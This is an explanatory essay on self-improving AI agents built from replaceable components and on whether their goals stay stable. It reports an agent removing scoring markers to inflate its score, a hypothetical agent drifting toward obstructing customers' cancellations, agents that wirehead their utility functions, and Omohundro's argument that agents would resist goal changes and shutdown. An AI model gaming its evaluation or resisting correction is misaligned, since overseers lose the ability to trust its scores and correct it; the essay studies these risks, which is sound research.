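# Replacing an AI system's software components and keeping its goals stable

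## How software improves when its components can be replaced

Programmers build most large software from components, which are parts, such as a planner, a memory or a tool, that they can replace without rewriting the rest. One version of a component can replace another if both have the same interface, meaning the agreed inputs and outputs. For example, a sorting routine takes a list of names and returns it in alphabetical order. The rest of the program relies only on that, so a programmer can replace a slow sorting method with a fast one without changing anything else.

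An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, often with tools such as a search engine. Many agents now share a construction that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as a base model, which is the trained language model itself, and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. *AgentSquare* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave four kinds of component fixed interfaces. The planning component takes a task description, plus feedback if there is any, and returns a list of subtasks. The reasoning component takes a subtask and returns a solution. The tool component takes a problem and returns the best match from a pool of tools. The memory component stores observations and returns the ones relevant to the current situation. The components came from sixteen existing agents, and the fixed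 interfaces allowed a planner from one agent to run with a memory from another, which made 1,050 combinations possible.

An interface specifies the form of the data that components exchange, but not the content. Two planners can both return a well-formed list of subtasks, and the program will run with either list, even if one of them would lead to an outcome the owner never wanted.

### The selection loop

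Once versions are interchangeable, people can improve software through a routine, without having to understand why one version works better than another. Someone writes a new version (variation) and runs it on a set of tasks (testing). A measurement called the selection score determines whether the version is kept (selection), and the kept versions become the starting point for the next round (retention).

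*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) sets out a compact form of the loop for agents that edit their own code. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive, the stored collection of earlier versions. The system edits a copy of the parent, runs the resulting child on every evaluation task, and takes the plain average as its score:

y(h) = (1/n) × (s₁(h) + s₂(h) + … + sₙ(h))

Here h is the child, n is the number of tasks, and sᵢ(h) is the child's result on task i. The child then joins the archive, and its ancestors stay there as possible parents. A stricter loop would discard every version that did not beat the current one.

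*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists ways in which an agent's self-improvement differs from natural selection, despite their resemblance. The agent proposes changes that are meant to be improvements, while mutations are random. It may also grade its own candidates instead of leaving selection to the environment, and it usually updates itself in place rather than producing offspring.

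A programmer or language model can create a new candidate system by writing a component to replace an old one. The system can also recombine existing components without changing them. Shang and colleagues used both methods, then tested the search without each one. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home, the full search found an agent that scored 0.695. The score was 0.649 without newly written components and 0.616 without recombination. The importance of each method varied a good deal by task. Removing recombination cut the score from 0.583 to 0.280 on a trip-planning test but did not lower it on a set of game tasks.

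Replacing the selection rule changes the standard for choosing components in that round and every later one, whereas a new planner or a new pairing of old parts is still judged by the existing score. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents could rewrite both the code that does the tasks and the code that proposes improvements, but in the main experiments they could not change the evaluation or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say this restriction helps stability and safety, though it also limits how much of itself the system can modify.

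### A customer-service agent with 81 possible assemblies

In an invented example, a company runs an agent that answers customers' messages. A planner turns each message into a series of steps. A memory stores earlier contacts and supplies them when they are relevant. A tool set looks up orders and changes accounts. A checker reads each draft reply and either approves it or sends it back, but has no part in deciding which version of the agent the company keeps. Engineers have written three versions of each of these four components, all with the same interfaces, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 assemblies. An assembly's selection score is the number of customers' problems it solves out of 100 past cases.

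The agent starts with version 1 of each of its four components and solves 60 cases. The engineers then test the components one at a time, replacing one, leaving the other three unchanged, and recording how many cases the agent solves. Each component has two alternative versions, so this takes eight trials. If the agent solves fewer than 60 cases in every trial, the engineers conclude that they already have the best agent.

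They are wrong, as these made-up scores show. Tool set 1 and checker 1 stay in place throughout.

| | Memory 1 | Memory 2 | Memory 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner 1 | 60 | 58 | 52 |
| Planner 2 | 57 | 59 | 56 |
| Planner 3 | 49 | 55 | 78 |

Suppose planner 3 with memory 3 solves 78 cases, the highest of all 81 scores. Testing one replacement at a time would never find this pair, because each component lowers the score when used without the other. Perhaps planner 3 splits a problem into twenty small steps and loses track of them unless the memory holds them all, while memory 3 returns more detail than a simpler planner can handle.

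If the two components contributed independently, their effects would add up. Planner 3 alone lowers the score by 11 points and memory 3 alone lowers it by 8, so together they should score 60 − 11 − 8 = 41. They actually score 78. The 37-point difference is the interaction between the components, which testing each one separately doesn't reveal. The best planner also depends on the memory it runs with, and is planner 1, 2 or 3 depending on the column.

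An archive is one way to avoid this problem. If the loop stores planner 3 despite its score of 49, instead of discarding everything below 60, a later child may add memory 3. Testing all 81 assemblies would also work, but the number of assemblies grows quickly (ten versions of each component would make 10,000), and each trial costs money. Shang and colleagues put the price of testing one simple agent on ALFWorld at about $60 in 2024. At that rate, testing all 1,050 of their combinations would have cost about $63,000.

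A compromise that takes less computing, drawn from the statistics of experiments, is to test a chosen subset of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes an agent with four optional parts, which can be switched on or off in 16 combinations. The experiment centered on eight of these, chosen so that each part's own effect could be separated from the effect of any pair. This halves the computing, but the effects of different pairs can't be separated from one another.

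The evidence that real agents behave like the invented table is only suggestive. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 subsets of five components with a small language model, on questions that require several steps of fact-finding. Adding structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the agent had only tool use, but raised it by 0.094 when the agent also had planning and reflection. Each configuration was run only once, however, and none of the twenty largest anomalies of this kind was statistically significant by itself. When Liu repeated the comparison with tool use alone over ten runs, the loss shrank to 0.018, well within noise. A statistical model in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount also predicted left-out configurations better than one with terms for pairs of components. Liu also switched components on and off, which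 is not quite the same as exchanging versions. The table therefore probably exaggerates how much the effect of one component depends on the others. Single tests may point the right way much of the time, but their results don't show when they are misleading.

### When the agent makes the changes

So far, engineers have replaced the components. Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own code, memory, tools or model weights (the numbers in the base model that are set by training). A self-evolving agent is an agent built on a language model that changes its own model, memory, tools or workflow in response to feedback. Lin and colleagues use the term only when a signal of success steers the changes, the changes outlast the current session, and no human approves each step. An agent that only saves every conversation does not qualify, because no signal of success steers what it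 stores. Ren and colleagues likewise exclude working notes that an agent discards when a task ends, but they count a lasting edit to the agent's own instructions.

Lin and colleagues write the process as

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

An updating rule f produces the agent's next version from its current version θₜ, the record τₜ of what it did, and the feedback rₜ it received. Parts of f may themselves belong to θ, in which case the agent can change how it updates itself.

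### A changed goal and a changed method

A goal is the outcome that a system's choices tend to bring about. This definition applies whether or not the system wants anything. In formal models, the goal is the utility function the agent maximises, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

An agent has goal stability if it pursues the same goal after self-modification as before, even if that goal is a terrible one. Goal drift is an unintended change of goal over one or many modifications. If the company decides that its agent should also sell insurance, and engineers rebuild it accordingly, the change is not drift because it was intended. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) recommends separate mechanisms for maintaining a goal and for revising it, on the ground that mixing them leads to rigidity or to uncontrolled drift.

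Other papers use the term more broadly. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) applies it to any gradual departure from an agent's original objective. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports drift in simulated stock-trading agents that was caused by earlier messages in their context, not by replaced components.

An agent's goal can change even as its capability improves. Suppose the company's agent gains permission to rewrite its own components and writes planner 4, which handles longer problems and raises the selection score from 78 to 85. The new planner tends to choose steps that keep the customer subscribed. Usually these steps also solve the customer's problem, since satisfied customers stay. But when a customer writes in to cancel, the new agent offers a discount, asks for a form, and offers another discount, whereas the old agent would have cancelled the subscription.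 The new agent is clearly more capable, but it has a different goal. The selection score did not reflect the change because none of the 100 test cases involved a customer who wanted to leave, so none distinguished keeping the customer from solving the customer's problem. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) makes the general point that competent behaviour does not imply that an agent is pursuing the correct goal.

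Suppose an agent that used to pass refunds to a human adds a tool for issuing them directly. Its daily work changes noticeably, but it still works towards the same outcome. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that writes itself a skill for sending bulk email. Its designers never intended that capability and might object to it, but the agent could still be using it for the goal they set. The book treats gaining unintended capabilities as a separate risk from drifting away from the original objective.

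*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formally distinguishes policy modification from utility modification. In its models, every action combines a move in the world with a choice about the agent itself. In policy modification, that choice sets the agent's next policy (the rule that takes it from its history to its next action), while the utility function stays the same. In utility modification, the choice sets the next utility function, and a new policy follows from it. The paper illustrates utility modification with a chess-playing agent that earns reward for legal moves and for wins. The agent finds a bug in the text interface that lets it submit a command in place of a move, and it uses the command to set its utility to 1 whatever happens. It then has no reason to play good chess, but it does have a reason to stop anyone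 from restoring the old function.

The same paper notes a difficulty in distinguishing a change of method from a change of goal. Any policy is optimal for a utility function that gives full marks exactly when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. Any change in method can therefore be described as a change of goal, and a record of behaviour cannot by itself settle which of them took place. In practice, it helps to have a situation where the candidate goals call for different actions, as the cancellation request does. Even then, there is no agreed test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the proposed measures of drift as early and unstandardised, and lists the line between drift and acceptable adaptation as an open problem.

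Any component of the company's agent, including its planner, memory, tools, checker and base model, can be replaced by another version that fits the same interface. The interface guarantees only that the new version is compatible with the other components. If an agent may replace all its components, what keeps its goal the same?

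## Three ways of choosing better components

Any mechanism that keeps the goal stable has to work through the procedure that accepts or rejects each new component. Researchers have built or designed three kinds of procedure. The first measures components while the program runs, the second uses a market in which components bid for the chance to act, and the third uses language models to write new versions, which are then tested.

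### Measurement in the running program

In *REx*, Porter, Grieves and colleagues (2016) built a web server that chose its own components while it served requests. Programmers wrote the components in Dana, a language in which each component declares the interfaces it provides and the ones it needs from others. Starting from the main component, REx looked up every component that fitted each needed interface, then did the same for the interfaces those components needed, until it had listed all 42 complete assemblies. They differed, for example, in whether the server cached recent files and whether it compressed its replies.

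REx ran one assembly for a short period, recorded the average response time, and then swapped in another without stopping the server. Choosing which assembly to run next is the hard part, because real users wait longer whenever a slow one is running. REx used Thompson sampling, a method that keeps a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity. Before each choice, it draws one value at random from every range and picks the option with the best draw. An option with few trials has a wide range, so it sometimes gets a good value and another trial, which rarely happens to an option with a long, poor record.

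REx estimated the 42 response times with a linear model, in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount in every assembly that includes it. A trial of one assembly therefore also gave information about every other assembly that shared a component with it. For the customer-service agent, a purely additive model would need nine numbers (a baseline and an effect for each of the eight alternative versions) instead of 81. But it would predict a score of 41 for planner 3 with memory 3, which actually scores 78, so a system using the model might take a long time to try that pair.

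The best assembly for the web server depended on the traffic. A cache, for instance, helps when visitors keep requesting the same files and adds needless work when they don't. REx found good assemblies for different patterns of traffic, although it had no information that it was assembling a web server. Its contribution was to shorten the search through a small set of options. People had written every component in advance and chosen response time as the score.

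### A market among components

A large program may have too many components for one central learner to track. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposes using prices instead. In this design, called agoric computing after the Greek word for a marketplace, the owners of storage and processor time charge components for using these resources. Each component passes its costs on to the component that requested its services, and may add a royalty as profit. The human user pays the final bill. A component that costs more than its customers will pay runs out of money and can no longer rent space on the machine.

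This was a design with no measured gains, and it never became a common way to build software. One difficulty is monopoly. If one component holds the only copy of a large table and sets its price to maximise profit, it will charge too much, and its customers will store copies of past answers to avoid paying, even where that wastes memory. A programmer can remove the waste by merging the table with its customers. But the merged component is then a monopolist towards whatever uses it, so the same reasoning leads to another merger, and eventually to a single program with no market. Computing time also became cheap while programmers' time stayed expensive, which left little reason to write pricing code.

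In the 1990s, Eric Baum built a learning program that ran a working market of components. He named it the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Each component is a small program with its own money, and only one controls the task at a time. At every step, each component computes a bid from the current state. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous controller, then acts and keeps any outside reward its action earns. The next winner then pays it for control. The machine deletes bankrupt components, while rich ones fund altered copies of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits.

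Suppose the customer-service company pays 10 units for each solved case. An order-lookup component buys control of a new case for 2 and finds the missing parcel. With that information, a refund component can expect to earn the 10, so it bids 7. The lookup component makes a profit of 5 and the refund component makes 3, even though only the refund component receives the company's payment. Now suppose another component buys the case for 7 and handles it so badly that no other component bids more than 4. It loses 3 units every time it does this, and soon goes bankrupt.

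Baum and Durdanovic (2000) based the system in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* on two rules. Under the property rule, exactly one component owns the whole task at any moment, and only the owner may act on it or sell it. Under conservation of money, components can pay one another, but new money enters only as reward from outside.

Baum arrived at these rules partly by asking why an older design, John Holland's classifier systems, had struggled. In a classifier system, many rules could act at once and share the credit. If two components can both act on a case and split the payment, neither owns the case's future value. A component that earns a quick fee by spoiling the case then bears only part of the loss, like a herder who overgrazes a common pasture.

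An accounting error that creates money does a different kind of damage. Suppose the program credited the seller of a case with 7 units but failed to charge the buyer. Two components could then sell the same case back and forth a thousand times, both growing richer, and the program would fill up with copies of them. When money is conserved, any gain by one component in such a loop is a loss for the other. Douglas Lenat encountered a similar problem in the early 1980s with EURISKO, a program that could rewrite its own rules of thumb and rated them by their usefulness. One rule earned a high rating by adding its own name to discoveries that other rules had made. EURISKO had no internal accounting to prevent this, and Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on a user who pruned unproductive rules by hand.

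Baum and Durdanovic tested their economy on Blocks World, a simulated table on which a hand must stack blocks to match a target. Starting from random code, it learned to solve almost all random problems with target stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed stacks of at most eight. It could unscramble only about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube. These are toy problems with a clear reward, and the two rules don't protect against a badly chosen reward. If the company paid for closed cases instead of solved ones, components that closed cases quickly would drive out the ones that solved them, even if both rules were followed.

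### Language models as authors of new versions

REx could only choose among existing components, and the Hayek machine created new ones by random alteration. A language model can read a component and its performance record, then write a plausible improvement. Shang and colleagues' AgentSquare, the 2024 system with four fixed interfaces, was an early search of this kind. Each round of writing and recombining components starts from the best agent so far. Fully testing every proposal would cost too much, so a language model predicts scores from earlier trials and the search skips unpromising designs. Across six benchmarks, AgentSquare's agents beat the best human designs by an average of 17.2%.

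AgentSquare's search program stays outside the agent, so finding a better agent in one round does not improve the search in the next.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the agent that solves the tasks also writes its own next version. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead of requiring a proof.

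The tasks are coding problems. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix problems in existing Python projects, often across several files, while a typical Polyglot task asks for a solution from scratch in one of several programming languages. The starting agent was deliberately simple. It had a frozen language model, meaning one whose weights never change, and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. The archive began with this one agent, and each run went through 80 rounds:

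1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one feature to add to itself.
3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary coding problem, with its own source code as the project to change. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, to check that it still runs and can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts 50 more on SWE-bench. The few strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
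5. A child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's. The program discards the rest.

The program chooses each parent with a probability roughly proportional to the agent's score and inversely proportional to the number of working children it already has, and this probability never falls to zero. In a simplified version, each agent's weight might be its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has four children would then get a weight of 0.08, and an agent that solves 30% and has no children would get 0.30, so the program would choose the weaker agent almost four times as often.

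On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0% for the starting agent to 50.0% for the best agent in the archive. On 50 Polyglot tasks it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always edit the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
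| Always edit the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The last row shows how much self-modification contributed. A search in which the original agent wrote every new version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, and letting improved agents do the editing added 11 more. Removing the archive had a larger effect, eliminating almost the whole gain. Two ancestors of the winning SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A loop that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them, much as the engineers in the customer-service example would discard planner 3.

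Only 51.3% of the children on SWE-bench could still edit code, so nearly half of the self-edits broke the agent. The useful edits were ones a programmer might have suggested. Agents could now view a file by line and replace a single piece of text, where the original could handle only whole files. They could also attempt a task several times and use another call to a language model to pick the best attempt.

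The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored almost the same on both, with 14.2% on the full benchmark. This is what one would expect if the search picked its winner partly for good luck on those 50 tasks. The improvement was still repeatable, as three separate runs on Polyglot reached an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

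Zhang and colleagues also replaced the base model in the finished agents to test whether the edits would help other models. The SWE-bench winner had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent, and with o3-mini it solved 33.0%, compared with 23.0%. The Polyglot winner raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count both sets of results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot results seem to be weak evidence for that.

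The agents could rewrite their own Python code, including their prompts, tools and workflow. They could not retrain the base model, change the benchmark, or change the rules for keeping an archive and choosing parents. In a side experiment, however, one agent raised its score by removing the markers that the scoring code looked for.

### Judging a version by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding tasks will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found the link rather weak. After each search, they compared the score that had guided it with the best score that each agent's descendants had reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

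Their alternative judges an agent by its clade, the biologists' term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The estimate for an agent a is

C(a) = S(a) / (S(a) + F(a))

where S(a) is the number of tests passed by a and all its descendants together, and F(a) is the number they failed. Suppose agent A passes 6 tests out of 10, and its two children pass 5 and 4. Agent B passes only 4 out of 10, but its children pass 7 and 8. Then C(A) = 15/30 = 0.50 and C(B) = 19/30 ≈ 0.63, so the search will tend to branch from B, the weaker coder with the better children.

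The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates creating agents from testing them. The earlier machine tested each new child immediately on a whole batch of tasks, so a child that failed nine tasks in a row kept using up tests. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, each step either creates one child or runs one agent on one task. The program creates a child whenever N^0.6 is at least as large as the number of agents in the archive, where N is the number of tests so far. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800. Thompson sampling, which REx also used, picks the agent to branch from using clade results and the agent to test using that agent's own results. The sampling explores less as the budget runs out.

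Clade results predicted the success of descendants better than individual scores did. The correlation was 0.78 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot, after Wang and colleagues excluded the test results that would have made the comparison circular. They also gave more weight to agents that had been tested more. Without the weighting, the advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller, at 0.51 against 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

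Wang and colleagues then ran both machines from the same starting agent, with 800 tests each. They also included SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent), which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as an agent that edits its own full codebase.

| | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor time | Polyglot | Processor time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 hours |
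| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 hours | 27.1% | 2,385 hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 hours | 30.5% | 347 hours |

The difference between 53.3% and 56.7% on 60 tasks is two tasks, which is weak evidence of a better agent. The saving in processor time is much more convincing, although part of it comes from running many steps in parallel. A larger run used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had checked to make sure the tasks were solvable. It raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that were not used in the search, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, compared with 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, with the same base model.

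The paper also proves that perfect knowledge of clade values would be enough to reproduce the original Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that proofs use no resources. The real program only approximates this ideal, using a limited number of test results. Looking at descendants helps the search keep agents whose benefits appear in later generations, but the tests still measure the same things, so it would not have exposed the planner that kept customers subscribed.

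### The successors of 2026

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects the scores reported for several of these systems, and the Mendel Gödel Machine has the highest. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and changed what an agent reads before it edits itself. In the earlier machines, an agent based each edit on the log of a single failed task. The new system sometimes gives the agent two of its own logs, from different tasks, and prompts it to find a weakness that would explain both. At other times, it gives an agent that failed a task the log of an agent from another branch of the archive that attempted the same task. The failing agent compares the two attempts and works out a change to its own code, without copying code from the other agent.

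A simple model shows why the extra log should help. Suppose an agent's design consists of L features, of which d are wrong, and each task needs k randomly chosen features to be right. The agent's chance of solving a task is then

P = ((L − d) / L)^k

With 20 features, 5 of them wrong, and 4 needed for each task, P is (15/20)^4, or about 0.32. After one failure, any of the four features might be to blame. If a second task fails because of the same defect, and the two tasks share only one feature, that feature must be the cause. Liu and colleagues prove that sound comparisons of this kind raise the chance of a successful repair. A language model still has to read the logs correctly and write the repair, and the researchers acknowledge that good evidence can lead to a bad edit.

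In the experiments, each system had 200 tests and created 24 new versions, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the base model. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent scored 68.3%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 73.3% and the Mendel version 78.3%. On a Polyglot subset, their scores were 50.8%, 77.9% and 93.2%. Mendel's Polyglot score fell to 74.6% without the comparison between branches and to 79.7% without the comparison between tasks. The agents evolved on Polyglot were then tested, without further changes, on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where the Mendel agent scored 26.7%, the starting agent 16.7% and the Huxley agent 13.3%. Liu and colleagues had the budget for only a few independent runs, so some of these gaps may be luck, but the gap on Polyglot is large.

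Before any self-editing, the agent solved 20% of SWE-bench tasks in the Darwin experiments, 40% in the Huxley experiments and 68.3% in the Mendel experiments. The task samples differ somewhat, and the Mendel experiments may also have used different starting code. For the Huxley experiments, however, Wang and colleagues took their starting agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's code and ran it with a newer base model. Much of the progress between these papers therefore seems to come from people replacing the base model, which the agents could not do.

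Other successors changed parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept fixed. One was the hand-written routine that turned an agent's logs into an instruction about what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, the 2026 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed routine works for coding because solving the tasks and editing the agent take the same skill. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not get better at rewriting its own code as a result. They therefore let the agent rewrite the routine as well.

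The resulting system made gains on Polyglot similar to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, where the older method did poorly without special adaptation. The agents' changes to their own improvement procedure included a lasting memory and a way to track performance across versions. When the researchers applied the evolved procedure to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, it could still produce better task-solvers. The base model stayed frozen, though in a preliminary experiment the system could modify its rule for choosing parents.

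*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes another 2026 system, Dream-RSI, which does the reverse. It improves its policy for exploring possible solutions by practising in simulations built from records of earlier searches, and leaves the underlying coding agent unchanged.

| System | What may change | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's prompts, tools and workflow | Base model, benchmark, choice of parents, routine that writes the improvement instructions |
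| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's prompts, tools and control logic | Base model, benchmark, search rules |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's code around the base model | Base model, benchmark, search rules |
| Hyperagents | The task-solving code and the code that proposes changes | Base model, evaluation, choice of parents (in the main experiments) |
| Dream-RSI | The exploration policy | The coding agent |

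Designers have been most reluctant to let a system change its scoring code. The Red Queen Gödel Machine partly allows this. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), it uses a reviewer agent to give an additional signal on each Polyglot task before the full evaluation, and it evolves the reviewer together with the coding agent. Part of the feedback can therefore change from round to round, though the Polyglot tests are still run after the review. By contrast, AIDE² keeps a self-rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, as *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports. Liu and colleagues likewise gave their agents no access to the private test cases or the test results during the search.

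Researchers freeze the base model mostly for practical reasons. Zhang and colleagues say that their 2025 design could in principle let an agent rewrite the scripts that train its base model, but that training one takes too much computing. Even with the base model frozen, a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Wang and colleagues treat the weights as fixed, like hardware, and name changing them as a next step. Some other self-improving systems update the weights. Ren and colleagues describe such updates as a slower but more stable way to consolidate what a system has learned, and changes to the surrounding code as faster and easier to reverse.

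One prototype is designed to let an agent change its own goals. Robol and Giorgini (2026), in *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, start from a belief-desire-intention agent, a classical design that stores its beliefs about the world, its goals and its current plans separately. Another module monitors the agent's experience. When the agent perceives something that it cannot interpret or use with its present knowledge and goals, the module has a language model write new goals, new reasoning and the code to act on them. The system keeps only the behaviour that succeeds in the environment. In a simulated world shared with other agents, the prototype began with a text description, a few basic commands and no goals specific to that world, and it found workable goals by itself. Robol and Giorgini give no scores, but they report that the agent had trouble carrying its learned behaviour forward, and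 that this got worse as the environment became more complex.

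## The view that an agent will protect its own goal

One well-known view is that an agent will keep its own goal stable. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its utility function from modification, whatever that function rewarded. This tendency would arise even if designers did not build it in, and they would have to work to prevent it.

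The argument is that self-modifications have lasting effects. A faster algorithm helps an agent with every later task, but even a small change of goal may do harm, measured by the agent's current goal, for as long as the agent runs. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, therefore expected capable systems to study themselves closely before changing anything.

Suppose a robot's utility function counts only the chess games it wins against good opponents, and someone tries to add checkers to it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, predicted that the robot would resist, because the new version would play less chess. With made-up numbers, the robot expects to win 1,000 chess games a year if it refuses the change, and 600 chess games plus 900 checkers games if it accepts. It has to decide before the change, so it uses its current function, which scores refusing at 1,000 and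 accepting at 600, even though the new function would score accepting higher.

The robot needs no separate instruction to preserve its goal, because it only has to predict the two futures and choose the one its present function rates higher. The argument therefore applies to many different goals. Philosophers call something that helps with a very wide range of goals a convergent instrumental goal, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists the preservation of final goals among the usual candidates. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow tested the idea with decision theory, supposing that an agent's basic desires are selected at random. He found a bias towards preserving desires, though *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that such biases are not guarantees.

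Omohundro also expected agents to write their goals down. Designers may at first leave a goal implicit in a complicated algorithm. But an agent that can predict its own future will foresee that later versions will modify themselves too, and those versions can serve the present goal reliably only if they can tell what it is. Otherwise, a random change or a malicious suggestion might turn an agent that loves books into one that burns them.

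He also thought agents would remove contradictions from their preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one trip after another and end up where it began. According to the expected utility theorem in economics, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way behaves as if it maximises some utility function.

Omohundro listed several exceptions. An agent might have a strange utility function that rewards it for storing a different one. An agent short of memory might delete parts of a large utility function that it never expects to use. In a conflict, an agent might add to its function a desire to take revenge even at a loss to itself, and let its opponents see this to deter them. A nearly bankrupt system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*,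 add that an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, which would make other agents more willing to deal with it.

In each of these cases the agent judges the change by its present goal, and the change is the best option. If a chess robot's owner will scrap it unless it accepts a change that leaves it with 600 games a year, it should accept, because otherwise it would get none. Anyone with enough power over an agent can therefore get it to change its goal even if its reasoning is sound.

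### Three ways to value a self-modification

The informal argument assumes that the agent compares futures in a particular way. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues examined what happens when it compares them in other ways. In their model, where each action also sets the agent's next policy or utility function, a utility function gives each step a value from 0 to 1, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. They define three agents, which assign different values Q to the same action:

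- Hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[uₜ + γV(π)]
- Realistic: Q = E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)]

E is the expected value according to the agent's beliefs. The agent's present utility function is uₜ and its present policy is π. The action installs the utility function uₜ₊₁ and the policy πₜ₊₁. V is the value of all later steps, which each agent calculates by its own rule.

The hedonistic agent values each future step by the utility function it will have then. The ignorant and realistic agents value every future step by their current utility function. The ignorant agent predicts the future as if its current policy will keep making the choices, even if it installs a different one, while the realistic agent predicts that the policy it installs will make the next choice.

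Suppose the customer-service agent has an explicit utility function that gives 1 for each message where the agent solves the customer's problem and 0 otherwise. The agent solves 78 out of 100, so its expected utility is 0.78 per message. With γ = 0.9, a value of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

The agent can answer the current message and keep its utility function, or answer it and install a function that always returns 1. After the switch it would have no reason to help anyone. Suppose it would then send every customer the same stock reply, which solves 10 problems out of 100.

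| Agent | Keep the function | Install the constant function | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 0.78 × 10 = 7.8 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Install |
| Ignorant | 0.78 × 10 = 7.8 | 0.78 × 10 = 7.8 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.78 × 10 = 7.8 | 0.78 + 0.9 × (0.10 × 10) = 1.68 | Keep |

The switch would in fact reduce the discounted number of solved problems from 7.8 to 1.68, and only the realistic agent predicts this.

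Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, always installing the constant function is an optimal policy, with a value of 1/(1 − γ), the highest any policy could have. Afterwards the agent may do anything. In the worst case, it works only to survive so that it can keep receiving its maximum score, and it could be hard to stop.

The ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in what they install at one step, so it has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so. The paper counts accidents as self-modification too, so a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer has changed its own future policy.

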